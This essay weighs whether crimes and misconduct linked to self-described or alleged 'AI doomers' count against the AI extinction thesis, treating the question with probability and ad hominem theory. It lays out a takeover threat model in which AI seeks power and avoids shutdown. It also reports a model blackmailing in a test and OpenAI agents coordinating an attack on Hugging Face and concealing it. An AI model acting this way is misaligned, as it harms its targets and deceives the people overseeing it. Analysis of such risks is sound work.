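# When the bad conduct of AI doomers counts against the case for extinction risk

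## What AI doomers claim and what some of them have done

"AI doomer" is an informal and often pejorative name for someone who thinks advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing human extinction. A few mathematicians voiced versions of this worry from the 1950s on, and from about 2000 a small circle of writers and researchers, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, made it their main subject. Public debate about it grew heated after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and "doomer" became the usual word for one side.

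Few of the people called "AI doomers" chose the name. Opponents use it to suggest that worry about extinction from AI reflects temperament or a creed. Some of the worried have adopted it as a joke about themselves, while others prefer to say that they work on AI safety. By April 2026 the word was appearing in crime reporting. Fortune ran *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) under a headline that ended with "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Critics now hold such cases against the belief. Whether they are right depends first on what the belief is, who holds it, and who did what.

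### A wide range of numbers

People in the field share their "p(doom)", a half-joking term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. These estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Some people count only literal extinction, while others include a future in which humans survive but have no say in what happens. Some estimates cover the next few decades, some cover all time, and some apply only if someone builds the technology.

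Some of the highest estimates of extinction risk come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Nate Soares, its president. Both have put the chance at 95% or more, and their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics often miss that their claim is conditional. They hold that extinction is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence (a machine far better than humanity at practically every mental task) with anything like present methods, but that governments could still forbid the attempt.

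Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, is also a doomer by most people's usage. He publicly puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20% within about thirty years. He has said that his own hunch is above one half, but that he lowers it because colleagues he respects are less worried. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who studies how safety methods fail, likewise puts the chance far below Yudkowsky's estimate. The two also differ about conduct, since Hubinger works at Anthropic, whose main activity Yudkowsky would like governments to stop.

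People who haven't built careers on this belief also hold it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or a comparably severe loss of human control was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least 10%. The survey measures opinion rather than danger, and researchers who answered may be more worried than those who didn't. Still, its results make it hard to describe the worry as limited to a sect, as does a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose house a man allegedly attacked three years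 later because he feared extinction from AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, disagrees and considers the danger close to nil.

### The case for the risk

Versions of the argument differ, but most of them need something like these five premises.

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly all mental work, and at some point they will probably succeed.
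2. Developers train such systems instead of writing their goals down line by line, so nobody can be sure what a system will pursue once it acts by itself.
3. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to gain power and to avoid a shutdown.
4. If the system were capable enough, people could not stop it, and what it did with the world would leave them no means to live.
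5. Companies and states compete, so somebody will build such a system before anyone knows how to give it safe goals.

Each premise has serious opponents. LeCun denies that a machine would seek power unless somebody designed it to. Other sceptics doubt that intelligence alone gives a system much control over the physical world. Still others expect developers to notice and correct problems in weak systems long before strong ones arrive.

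People who accept the same argument can still reach very different estimates. If each of the five premises has a 99% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five hold with a probability of 95%. At 80% each, the probability is about 33%, and at 50% each it is 3%. So a person can arrive at an estimate near the bottom of the range without thinking any single premise absurd. Yudkowsky has objected that people who split a prediction into many stages tend to give each one too low a probability, and forget that the same outcome can come about in other ways. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish the right probabilities.

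### Three claims that often travel together

Public argument about doomers tends to run together three claims which can be true or false separately.

The **extinction thesis** is the factual claim that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone. Its truth depends on the machines, the people who build them and how the rest of the world responds. "Substantial" has no exact threshold, but a 10% chance of everyone dying would count as substantial in any other field.

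The **precaution claim** is that this chance justifies drastic measures now, such as a ban on training the most powerful systems. It depends on the extinction thesis or something close to it, and on judgments about what harm the measures would do and whether they would work. A person can accept a 10% risk and still reject a ban, perhaps because she thinks a ban in one country would let more careless developers elsewhere take the lead. Someone else may want the ban even though he thinks the risk is nearer 1%.

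The **trust claim** is that the people and groups who warn of the risk deserve belief or influence. It concerns their character, competence and judgment. A person can be right or wrong about AI whether or not they are honest and careful.

Bad conduct need not count equally against all three. When a donor steals, the theft bears directly on whether anybody should have trusted him with money, but only indirectly, if at all, on how neural networks behave. The indirect connection still matters to many people, because most citizens cannot check the five premises themselves and rely on someone's word. If they lose trust in the speakers, they lose part of their reason for believing the thesis.

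### When a fact counts against a claim

A fact is evidence against a claim if the fact is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the fact if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and a ratio above 1 counts for it. If the ratio is exactly 1, even a shocking fact has no bearing on the claim.

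Suppose 100 patients have sore throats and 20 of them have a bacterial infection. A swab comes back negative for 10% of the infected patients and 90% of the others, which makes 2 infected patients and 72 uninfected ones. A negative result therefore cuts a patient's chance of infection from 20% to 2 in 74, or just under 3%. The likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth. Now suppose that one patient in ten is rude to the nurse, whether infected or not. Then 2 infected patients and 8 uninfected ones are rude. The nurse may have good reason to send a rude patient home, but his chance of infection is still 2 in 10, or 20%.

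To test the extinction thesis against crimes by some of its believers, we compare how probable those crimes would be if advanced AI is deadly with how probable they would be if it is harmless. The same crimes can have a very different ratio for the trust claim, because untrustworthy people commit fraud more often than trustworthy ones do. Both calculations require a correct statement of the facts. So far it is established only that prosecutors accuse a man of attempted murder and that his lawyer attributes the episode to psychosis, not that a doomer tried to murder the head of OpenAI.

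### Sam Bankman-Fried

The best-proven case is one of fraud, not violence. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after it emerged that billions of dollars in customer deposits had gone to his own trading firm. A New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

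Bankman-Fried belongs in this history because he was the most famous donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum and treats risks to humanity's survival as a leading cause. His charity, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and within months had committed more than $160 million, part of it to AI safety research. It is debatable whether he was a doomer himself, but the fund's staff took the thesis seriously. In September 2022 they offered large prizes to anyone who could change their minds about it, and they estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if human-level AI arrives by 2070. His companies also put about $500 million into Anthropic, a company at the frontier of AI development.

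Of all the people in these cases, Sam Bankman-Fried was the closest to the movement's organisations, and respected figures in the movement had advised him and vouched for him. The whole staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned within days of the collapse and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders in the strongest terms. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to pay back about $27 million to the bankrupt estate. Nobody has shown that the staff or the grant recipients knew of the fraud. That is a real defence against the charge of complicity, but a weaker one against the charge of poor judgment, which is what matters for the trust claim.

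### The Zizians

Almost all the deaths in this history are linked to one small circle. The press calls its members Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as their leader. The members do not use the name and dispute that they are a group with a leader. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026) describes them as young and highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical views on veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

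Investigators link the Zizians to six deaths in three states. In 2022 a member died in California during an attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind. On New Year's Eve that year, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025. That same month, a US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a member of the group, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont. Sources disagree on the total number of deaths. *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania*, by Ramer and CBS News, gives six, while *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, which Ngo wrote for a strongly partisan outlet, gives eight.

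Much of this remains unproven in court. The daughter, Michelle Zajko, has been in custody in Maryland since February 2025, and in June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged her with first-degree murder and conspiracy. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that he conceded there is no "smoking gun" and that he does not know who her accomplices were, but that he is certain she took part. His case rests on matching shell casings, phone messages and a recording from a neighbour's doorbell camera, on which a voice says "Mom". In an open letter in April 2025, Zajko wrote, "I didn't murder my parents," and in court filings she has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. Law & Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that when the prosecutor announced the charges, Maryland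 and Vermont both had weapons cases against her, and her transfer to Pennsylvania had not yet been arranged.

In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty over Maland's death. According to allegations in court records, she got out of the car and fired at the agents without warning, and agents then shot Bauckholt when he tried to draw a gun. The agents had said that they stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes a July 2026 motion in which the defence said that the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided to detain the pair on suspicion of smuggling people. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that a hearing on 28 September 2026 was the first in more than a year. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, and the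 judge set the next hearing for 23 November.

LaSota, the supposed leader, faces no charge over any of the killings. She is charged with illegal possession of guns and ammunition, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), which relays the Baltimore Banner's court reporting. She has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in Baltimore on 12 November 2026, she chose to represent herself against the judge's repeated advice. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) also reports this decision. Ngo adds that Maryland suspended its own gun case against her in August.

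The circle was once fairly close to the organisations that warn about AI. It grew out of the Bay Area's rationalist community, a network that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking, and LaSota had attended the community's events. By 2019 the relationship had turned hostile. That November, police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with ties to MIRI. The four had come to denounce both organisations. In the years that followed, before the killings of 2025, people in the community published warnings about LaSota.

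The landlord, the elderly couple and the border agent who were killed had nothing to do with building AI. Prosecutors say the Zajkos were estranged from their daughter, and Ngo notes that Lind was killed before he could testify against the members accused of attacking him in 2022. Ngo rightly lists "AI doomerism" among the circle's beliefs, along with veganism, anarchism and a private theory about the two halves of the brain. But none of the allegations about the six deaths describes an attempt to prevent extinction by AI. If the belief contributed, it did so indirectly, perhaps by bringing intense and isolated people together, or by getting them used to the thought that everything was at stake.

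### The Stop AI co-founder

Stop AI is a small protest group in the Bay Area that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members commit to nonviolence and are known for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices and getting arrested there. In November 2025, one of its co-founders assaulted a fellow member. According to the group, the co-founder wanted access to its money and the victim refused. The co-founder also said things that amounted to giving up nonviolence, and the victim came to fear that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

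The group expelled him, cut him off from its funds, told the police and warned the companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors for part of a day. When his colleagues went to look for him, he was gone.

This case is the reverse of Bankman-Fried's in most respects. The conduct was on a small scale, and the public evidence for it comes from the victim and the group, without a court finding. Stop AI said it feared what he might do to the companies' employees, but did not accuse him of attacking them. Yet he had helped to found the organisation, and he had allegedly changed his mind about its rule against violence. The record also includes the response of the people best placed to hide the affair. They made it public within days, though this did them some harm, and warned the companies they oppose.

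### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an outer gate on fire, but security staff put the fire out and nobody was hurt. Police say that less than an hour later the same man was at OpenAI's headquarters, threatening to burn the building down and kill the people inside. They arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama there. He was a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston who worked part-time in a pizzeria and attended a community college.

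Unlike the Zizian cases, this one has an alleged motive that leads straight to the extinction thesis. According to the federal complaint, as Lozano and Oyekanmi reported it, Moreno-Gama was carrying a document about the risk that AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction". It contained threats against Altman, and the names and addresses of AI executives were on it as well. One sentence in it reads almost like an argument: "if I am going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he allegedly wrote, then he had to lead by example. (Whether the thesis gives anyone a reason for violence is a separate question, and nearly all who hold it say that it does not.)

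Prosecutors have charged him in both state and federal court. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and carry a sentence of 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). The federal charges concern an unregistered firearm and the destruction of property with explosives, and carry maximum terms of 10 and 20 years respectively. The US Attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. By May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack, which could matter to the charge of attempting to murder him.

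Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May (SFist, *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty*, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the incident a property crime at best and accused prosecutors of inflating it to please a billionaire (El Nuevo Día, *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*, 2026). The district attorney replied that she would have acted the same way for any resident of the city. After the plea, Ward said her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger from AI and then had a mental health crisis (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had only recently become unwell.

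The defence was more specific at a hearing on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which would move him from the ordinary criminal process into treatment. Ward said that he had been in acute psychosis during the incident, but that the defence was not asking for diversion for now. The judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

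Psychosis and the extinction thesis can both be part of the explanation for what he did. Even if he was psychotic, his fears appear to have come from a public debate that he had followed for two years. The diagnosis makes it harder to treat the attack as what the belief leads to in a sound mind. It is also in some tension with the FBI's description of the attack as planned and targeted, although illness does not rule out planning. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were trying to identify a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had telephoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

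His known tie to an organisation is weak. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, said that he had no role in the group. He had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages there. By PauseAI's account, none of them explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI has an obvious interest in making his involvement look small, but it disclosed the ambiguous message itself. Discord banned him after the attack for conduct outside its platform.

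Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models. On the day of the attack, he said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate over AI. Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small son, hoping to deter the next attacker. He asked for calmer rhetoric and pointed to a critical New Yorker profile of him published a few days earlier. In the same post, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

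The suspects in a second incident in April reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama. Although the incident gave the impression of a wave of attacks, it should not be counted as another attack by doomers without evidence of the suspects' motive.

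## The arguments from bad followers to a bad idea

Critics who bring up Bankman-Fried, the Zizians or the firebomb at Altman's gate draw different conclusions. Some suggest that the extinction thesis is false. Others mean only that nobody should listen to the people who spread it, or that spreading it gets people hurt. An association argument is any argument from the bad conduct of some believers to a conclusion against what they believe. Critics make at least four such arguments, of varying quality.

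### Four association arguments

The simplest is guilt by association:

1. Some people who believe the extinction thesis are bad people.
2. Whatever bad people believe is probably false.
3. So the extinction thesis is probably false.

Hardly anyone makes this argument explicitly, since the second premise would also refute arithmetic, which bad people believe too. The closest example is *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism*, a June 2023 post by an ancient historian on the blog Book and Sword. The historian thinks that readers who judge the doomers' ideas from scratch will "miss a lot of essential context". Part of that context, by the historian's account, is that three major figures in the community have endorsed a racial hierarchy of IQ. But the post doesn't call the extinction thesis false, and the historian disclaims any expertise on chatbots. The complaint that a community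 keeps falling for bad ideas is about its judgment, so it can weaken the trust claim. For such views on race to count against the extinction thesis itself, they would have to be more common among doomers if AI is harmless than if it is deadly, and it is hard to see why they would be.

A more careful critic leaves the truth of the thesis alone and tries to discount the witnesses:

1. Most people who believe in the danger do so because certain other people warn of it.
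2. Those other people are dishonest or careless, or they gain something by warning.
3. So their warnings deserve little weight.

Wallens (2026) argues this way about industry insiders in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*. She asks why their companies refuse to shut the systems down if they think extinction is imminent. She adds that they can't answer basic follow-up questions, such as how the machines would carry out the killing. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made a similar charge in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website, a16z. He wrote that AI safety experts and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. The argument is against the trust claim, and through it the belief of anyone who relied on these people's word.

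Andreessen is better known for a diagnosis in the same essay, which goes roughly like this:

1. The people who warn of extinction form a cult of a familiar type, which expects a catastrophe, a struggle led by the devout, and a purified world afterwards.
2. Members of such cults reach extreme beliefs by working each other into a frenzy, and not because they know something that outsiders don't.
3. So their extreme beliefs should not determine laws.

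He matches the movement to Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism phrase by phrase, and reminds readers that California also produced the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family. The fit is loose, and even a good fit would prove little. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes the usual sequence of an apocalyptic story: a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, and a rescue. One of its examples of the moment of danger is an approaching asteroid, and an astronomer who had really found one would tell a story with the same sequence.

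Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, offer a very different diagnosis. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These range from the wish to improve human beings by technology to the view that the far future should be our first moral concern. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue along these lines:

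1. The drive to build artificial general intelligence (a system able to do nearly any mental task a person can) owes much to ideologies with roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.
2. The eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build it.
3. So the systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the movement uses talk of "safety" to evade accountability.

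They mainly criticise the people who build AI, whether or not those people fear it. They advise researchers to work on systems for defined tasks and give up on all-purpose ones, and many doomers would agree. Globaia, which summarises the paper for lay readers, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in question. If either diagnosis is right, it damages the trust claim and makes the number of people who believe the extinction thesis poor evidence for it. But neither diagnosis gives any reason to think that a superintelligence would be harmless. Each also requires proof that the vice produced the belief, since the same people could have both without one causing the other.

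After the attack on Altman's house in April 2026, some critics turned to what the idea moves people to do:

1. If AI is about to kill everyone, almost any act that might prevent it can seem justified.
2. Some people who believe this have begun to act on it.
3. So the idea is dangerous, and the people who spread it share responsibility for what follows.

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes the argument bluntly, accusing the doomers of building an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". It also includes the second April incident in the same wave, without evidence of a motive. Wes Martin's *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, in RealClearMarkets, is milder. Martin acknowledges legitimate questions about AI safety but objects to apocalyptic language that unstable people may take as a call to arms.

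An idea can be both dangerous and true, like a working recipe for nerve gas, so this argument does not count against the extinction thesis. It can weaken the precaution claim, because any panic and violence that a campaign for drastic measures causes must be weighed against its benefits. It can also weaken the trust claim if the speakers are reckless about who is listening.

### Why textbooks call such arguments fallacies

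All four are related to the ad hominem, Latin for "to the person". Aikin's *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* (2025) gives its basic form: a speaker makes a claim, the speaker has an objectionable character, and therefore the claim is unacceptable. The inference fails because a speaker's character does not affect whether the claim is true, and a terrible person can have excellent reasons. Logicians therefore class the ad hominem as a fallacy of relevance.

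Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists three common kinds of ad hominem argument. The abusive kind cites a personal fault, as when someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because the police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence, though she may still know a lot about wetlands. The circumstantial kind alleges self-interest, as Andreessen does when he says that doomers are paid. The third, tu quoque ("you too"), points to a mismatch between words and deeds, as Wallens does when she asks why the companies keep their machines running. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* puts guilt by association in the same family, along with the genetic fallacy of judging a belief by its origin, which the cult diagnosis arguably commits.

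This classification is more recent than it may seem. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* traces the phrase back through medieval commentators to Aristotle. For most of that time it meant arguing from premises that one's opponent had already conceded. John Locke still used it this way in 1689, and nobody thought such arguments were a mistake. (The Dossier argues ad hominem in this old and respectable sense, from the doomers' own premise about extinction to what else that premise would commit them to.) In 1826 Richard Whately called it a fallacy to present such an argument as if it settled the matter for everybody. The modern meaning was complete by 1882, when William Stanley Jevons defined the ad hominem as an argument that rests on the character or position of the people involved instead of the merits of the case. Twentieth-century textbooks, such as Irving Copi's,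 taught it to generations of students as one of a list of fallacies.

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin called that textbook treatment "debased, worn-out and dogmatic", and many theorists have since come to accept some ad hominem arguments. Hitchcock goes furthest, holding that a fallacy must be a mistake in reasoning that people often make and that often deceives, and that personal attacks in real life seldom qualify. In one of his examples, Brigitte Bardot was campaigning against the Canadian seal hunt, and a fur industry executive wrote to a newspaper to point out that French courts had repeatedly convicted her of inciting hatred. The letter did not show that the hunt was acceptable, but Hitchcock thinks it was fair to question her standing on the issue. The press had reported only an appeal from Bardot, without arguments, and had covered it chiefly because she was a celebrity.

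Hitchcock is generous to people who argue in public, while Aikin thinks bad ones are everywhere. Both accept that bias or bad character can put a listener on guard, but deny that it shows a claim to be false. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford put the same idea in terms of probability. They argue that the strength of a classic "fallacy" depends on its content, not on its form alone. We would measure that strength by its likelihood ratio.

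### When we rely on someone's word

In *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, Bondy (2016) imagines a mother whose daughter Marla accuses her sister Carla of stealing her shoes. Carla says she couldn't have done it because she was asleep. The mother has often caught Marla lying but has never caught Carla, so she believes Carla. She has judged an argument by the character of the person who made it, and she is right to, because her only evidence for the premise "I was asleep" is Carla's word. If the bedroom had a camera, she could check the recording and wouldn't need to consider either daughter's character.

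Discounting a doomer's warning is reasonable on the same condition. Aikin asks whether the people whose word we rely on are competent in the matter, whether they are sincere, and whether they have dealt fairly with contrary evidence. Misconduct can bear on one of these and not the others. Bankman-Fried's fraud is excellent evidence against his sincerity but weak evidence about whether he understood neural networks. Being paid to work on AI safety may bias someone, although plenty of people took such jobs because they were already worried.

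Learning that a warning came from a paid alarmist is a reason to disregard the warning, but it isn't evidence that the danger is absent. Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies are dangerous. A careful expert warns about 8 of the dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so her warning raises the chance of danger from 10% to 8 in 26, or about 31%. Another adviser is paid to raise alarms and warns about all 100, so his warning leaves the chance at 10%. A listener who discovers that her trusted expert was in fact a paid alarmist should therefore go back to 10%, and has no reason to go to zero. Even if Andreessen's remark about paid doomers were true of every one of them, it would only return his readers to whatever they had other grounds to believe.

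When someone gives reasons instead of asking to be trusted, their character is usually irrelevant. Aikin says that arguments are built to be "speaker-neutral", so a valid syllogism stays valid when a fraudster recites it. He makes two exceptions that matter here. An insincere author can make loose reasoning look tight in a long chain of technical steps, and an arguer can leave out facts that would weaken the conclusion. For example, young people with book bags on a campus are probably students, but not if they are also wearing visitor badges.

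The case for extinction is long and somewhat technical, so both exceptions apply to it. But LeCun and other opponents have attacked the argument publicly and in detail for years, and they have every incentive to point out facts the doomers leave out. A reader who looks at both sides therefore depends much less on the doomers' honesty than the mother depends on Carla's.

### What a reader can check

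How much of the risk case rests on someone's word? The five premises that most versions of it need are a mixture.

| Premise | What a reader can check | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are trying to outdo people at nearly all mental work and will probably succeed | Their stated aims, and published tests of their systems | Forecasts of whether and when they will succeed |
| Nobody can be sure what a trained system will pursue | Public accounts of how training works | Researchers' word that they have no reliable way to read a system's goals |
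| A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to gain power | The reasoning, which fits on a page | Whether real systems will act on it outside experiments |
| People could not stop such a system | The steps of the argument | Judgments about machines that don't exist yet |
| Competition means that somebody will build it | Investment, and the public conduct of companies and states | What leaders would agree to behind closed doors |

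Trust matters most for the fourth premise. It also matters a great deal for numerical estimates of the risk, because readers can't derive Hinton's or LeCun's from published data and have to rely on their testimony. Reports of what insiders privately believe are also testimony.

Some readers will check very little of this, and for them a loss of trust removes most of the case. But misconduct is a reason to lose that trust only if the people they relied on committed it. None of the premises rested on the word of the accused firebomber or LaSota. These readers are relying on the opinions of Hinton, Hubinger and the researchers who answered the 2024 survey, who had no part in the crimes.

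Critics have a fair point about the people who vouched for Bankman-Fried, since misjudging a man they knew is some evidence of poor judgment in general. It is weaker evidence about their judgment of machine learning, because people taken in by a fraudster may still read a technical paper correctly.

### If Hinton counts, does a criminal count too?

Doomers like to cite Hinton. A critic might reply that if good company counts for the thesis, bad company must count against it.

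Consistency requires applying the same test to both men, though the results are very different. Hinton helped develop the methods behind present systems and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. The man accused of the firebombing studied at a community college and had followed the debate online. Learning that he accepted the extinction thesis made nobody more confident in it, so learning what he allegedly did doesn't require anyone to become less confident.

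The demand for consistency does cause trouble for doomers elsewhere. Anyone who cites Hinton for his distinction has to cite LeCun too, because the two shared a Turing Award. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts it as an error to rely on only some of the authorities when they disagree. A doomer who once pointed to Bankman-Fried's money as a sign that serious people worried about the risk should take that back. And anyone who recommends the thesis because decent, thoughtful people believe it is judging it by its believers' character, so they can't complain when somebody brings up the believers who behave badly.

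Hinton's authority also has limits. In his October 2026 article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight* calling Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade "not unreasonable". Ball reasonably objects to the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. Skill with neural networks prepares someone well to judge whether a system's goals can go wrong, but much less well to judge whether armies and governments could stop it.

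### What the critics say besides

Aikin describes an inference that tempts people under personal attack. They reason that their opponents would use better arguments if they had them, so insults must be all they have, and that their own case must therefore be strong. A doomer who read only The Dossier might reason this way and would be mistaken, because critics also have objections that don't depend on any doomer having broken the law.

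One argument is that nothing could prove the thesis wrong. Andreessen asked in the a16z essay what the testable hypothesis was, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they say, critics expect to destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about today's systems that data could refute, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour in a chatbot is little evidence of its goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which they say is possible but silly to believe without specific evidence.

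A defender replied under the essay that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, and that a chain of reasoning can be sound before anyone has run an experiment. That is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares still have to count good behaviour against their theory, because they cite cases of AI misbehaviour as support for it. If misbehaviour makes the theory more likely, its absence must make it at least slightly less likely, and most conversations with chatbots go well. Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they also say that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever observe. If it does predict that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it.

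A related objection is that direct evidence is missing. Barnett and colleagues found that the book's main chapter on why AI goals go wrong contains about 800 words of dialogue between fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research. They found six kinds of real incident in an online appendix, including blackmail by a model in a test and a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts. To them, these look like rare and very human failings, not signs of an alien mind.

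They made this objection in November 2025, and later events have weakened it more than any of their others. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, answers it with the events of the following summer. Some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, planned it on message boards they had built, and tried to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated, felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate is her own judgment, but the escape, the coordination and the attempted concealment are better documented, and they support the second and third premises of the risk case. They don't show that any system wants to kill people. Futrelle himself says that the agents displayed no superhuman intelligence, so the fourth premise is about as open as before.

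Other critics doubt that present systems will lead to a superintelligence that kills everyone. Andreessen's version of this argument is weak. He says AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Doomers answer that a system can work steadily towards an outcome without being alive or feeling anything, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

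Barnett and colleagues have a better version. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which produced creatures that like ice cream, though nobody could have predicted that from the pressure to reproduce. But evolution can adjust only the genome, while gradient descent, the usual training method, directly adjusts every numerical setting in the network. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like bringing up a child. If everyone around her thinks lending at interest is immoral, she will probably grow up to agree.

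They also reject the claim that humanity gets only one try. They argue that there is a long middle stretch between a helpless system and an all-powerful one. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily switch it off but it can't take over the world. Developers can find and fix problems during that stretch, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AIs to dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, they will one day be mature, and then they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you".

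This is probably the best objection to the thesis. The main question is whether people will discover the failures that matter while they can still correct them. The Hugging Face attack supports both sides, because people discovered it and responded, but only after it had happened.

Finally, critics say that the industry profits from the story. Ball thinks that technology companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and that the fear sells AI. Andreessen says instead that the fear helps some people to restrict AI and keep out competitors. He borrows two terms from American Prohibition, "Baptists" for the sincere reformers and "Bootleggers" for those who, as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised him, earn money from regulation. Doomers reply that the warnings are older than the present industry, and Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,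 which came out in 2014. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to forbid the industry's main project.

The profit motive is a fair reason to discount what companies say about their own products. That reason would hold even if every doomer were honest and peaceful, but it is a circumstantial ad hominem, and it can't show whether the machines are safe. It also applies to both sides, since Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize would lose money if governments banned the most powerful systems.

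Nearly all the criticism of the extinction thesis would therefore stand even if every believer had behaved well. Barnett and colleagues would have nothing to remove. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's method theological, but they don't mention crimes, and they warn outsiders against dismissing the two as religious leaders. Andreessen would lose a passing mention of Bankman-Fried, and his comparison with violent cults would be somewhat less menacing. Gebru and Torres could still object to the ideologies. The articles in The Dossier and RealClearMarkets would lose most of their evidence, but they barely address whether AI will kill anyone.

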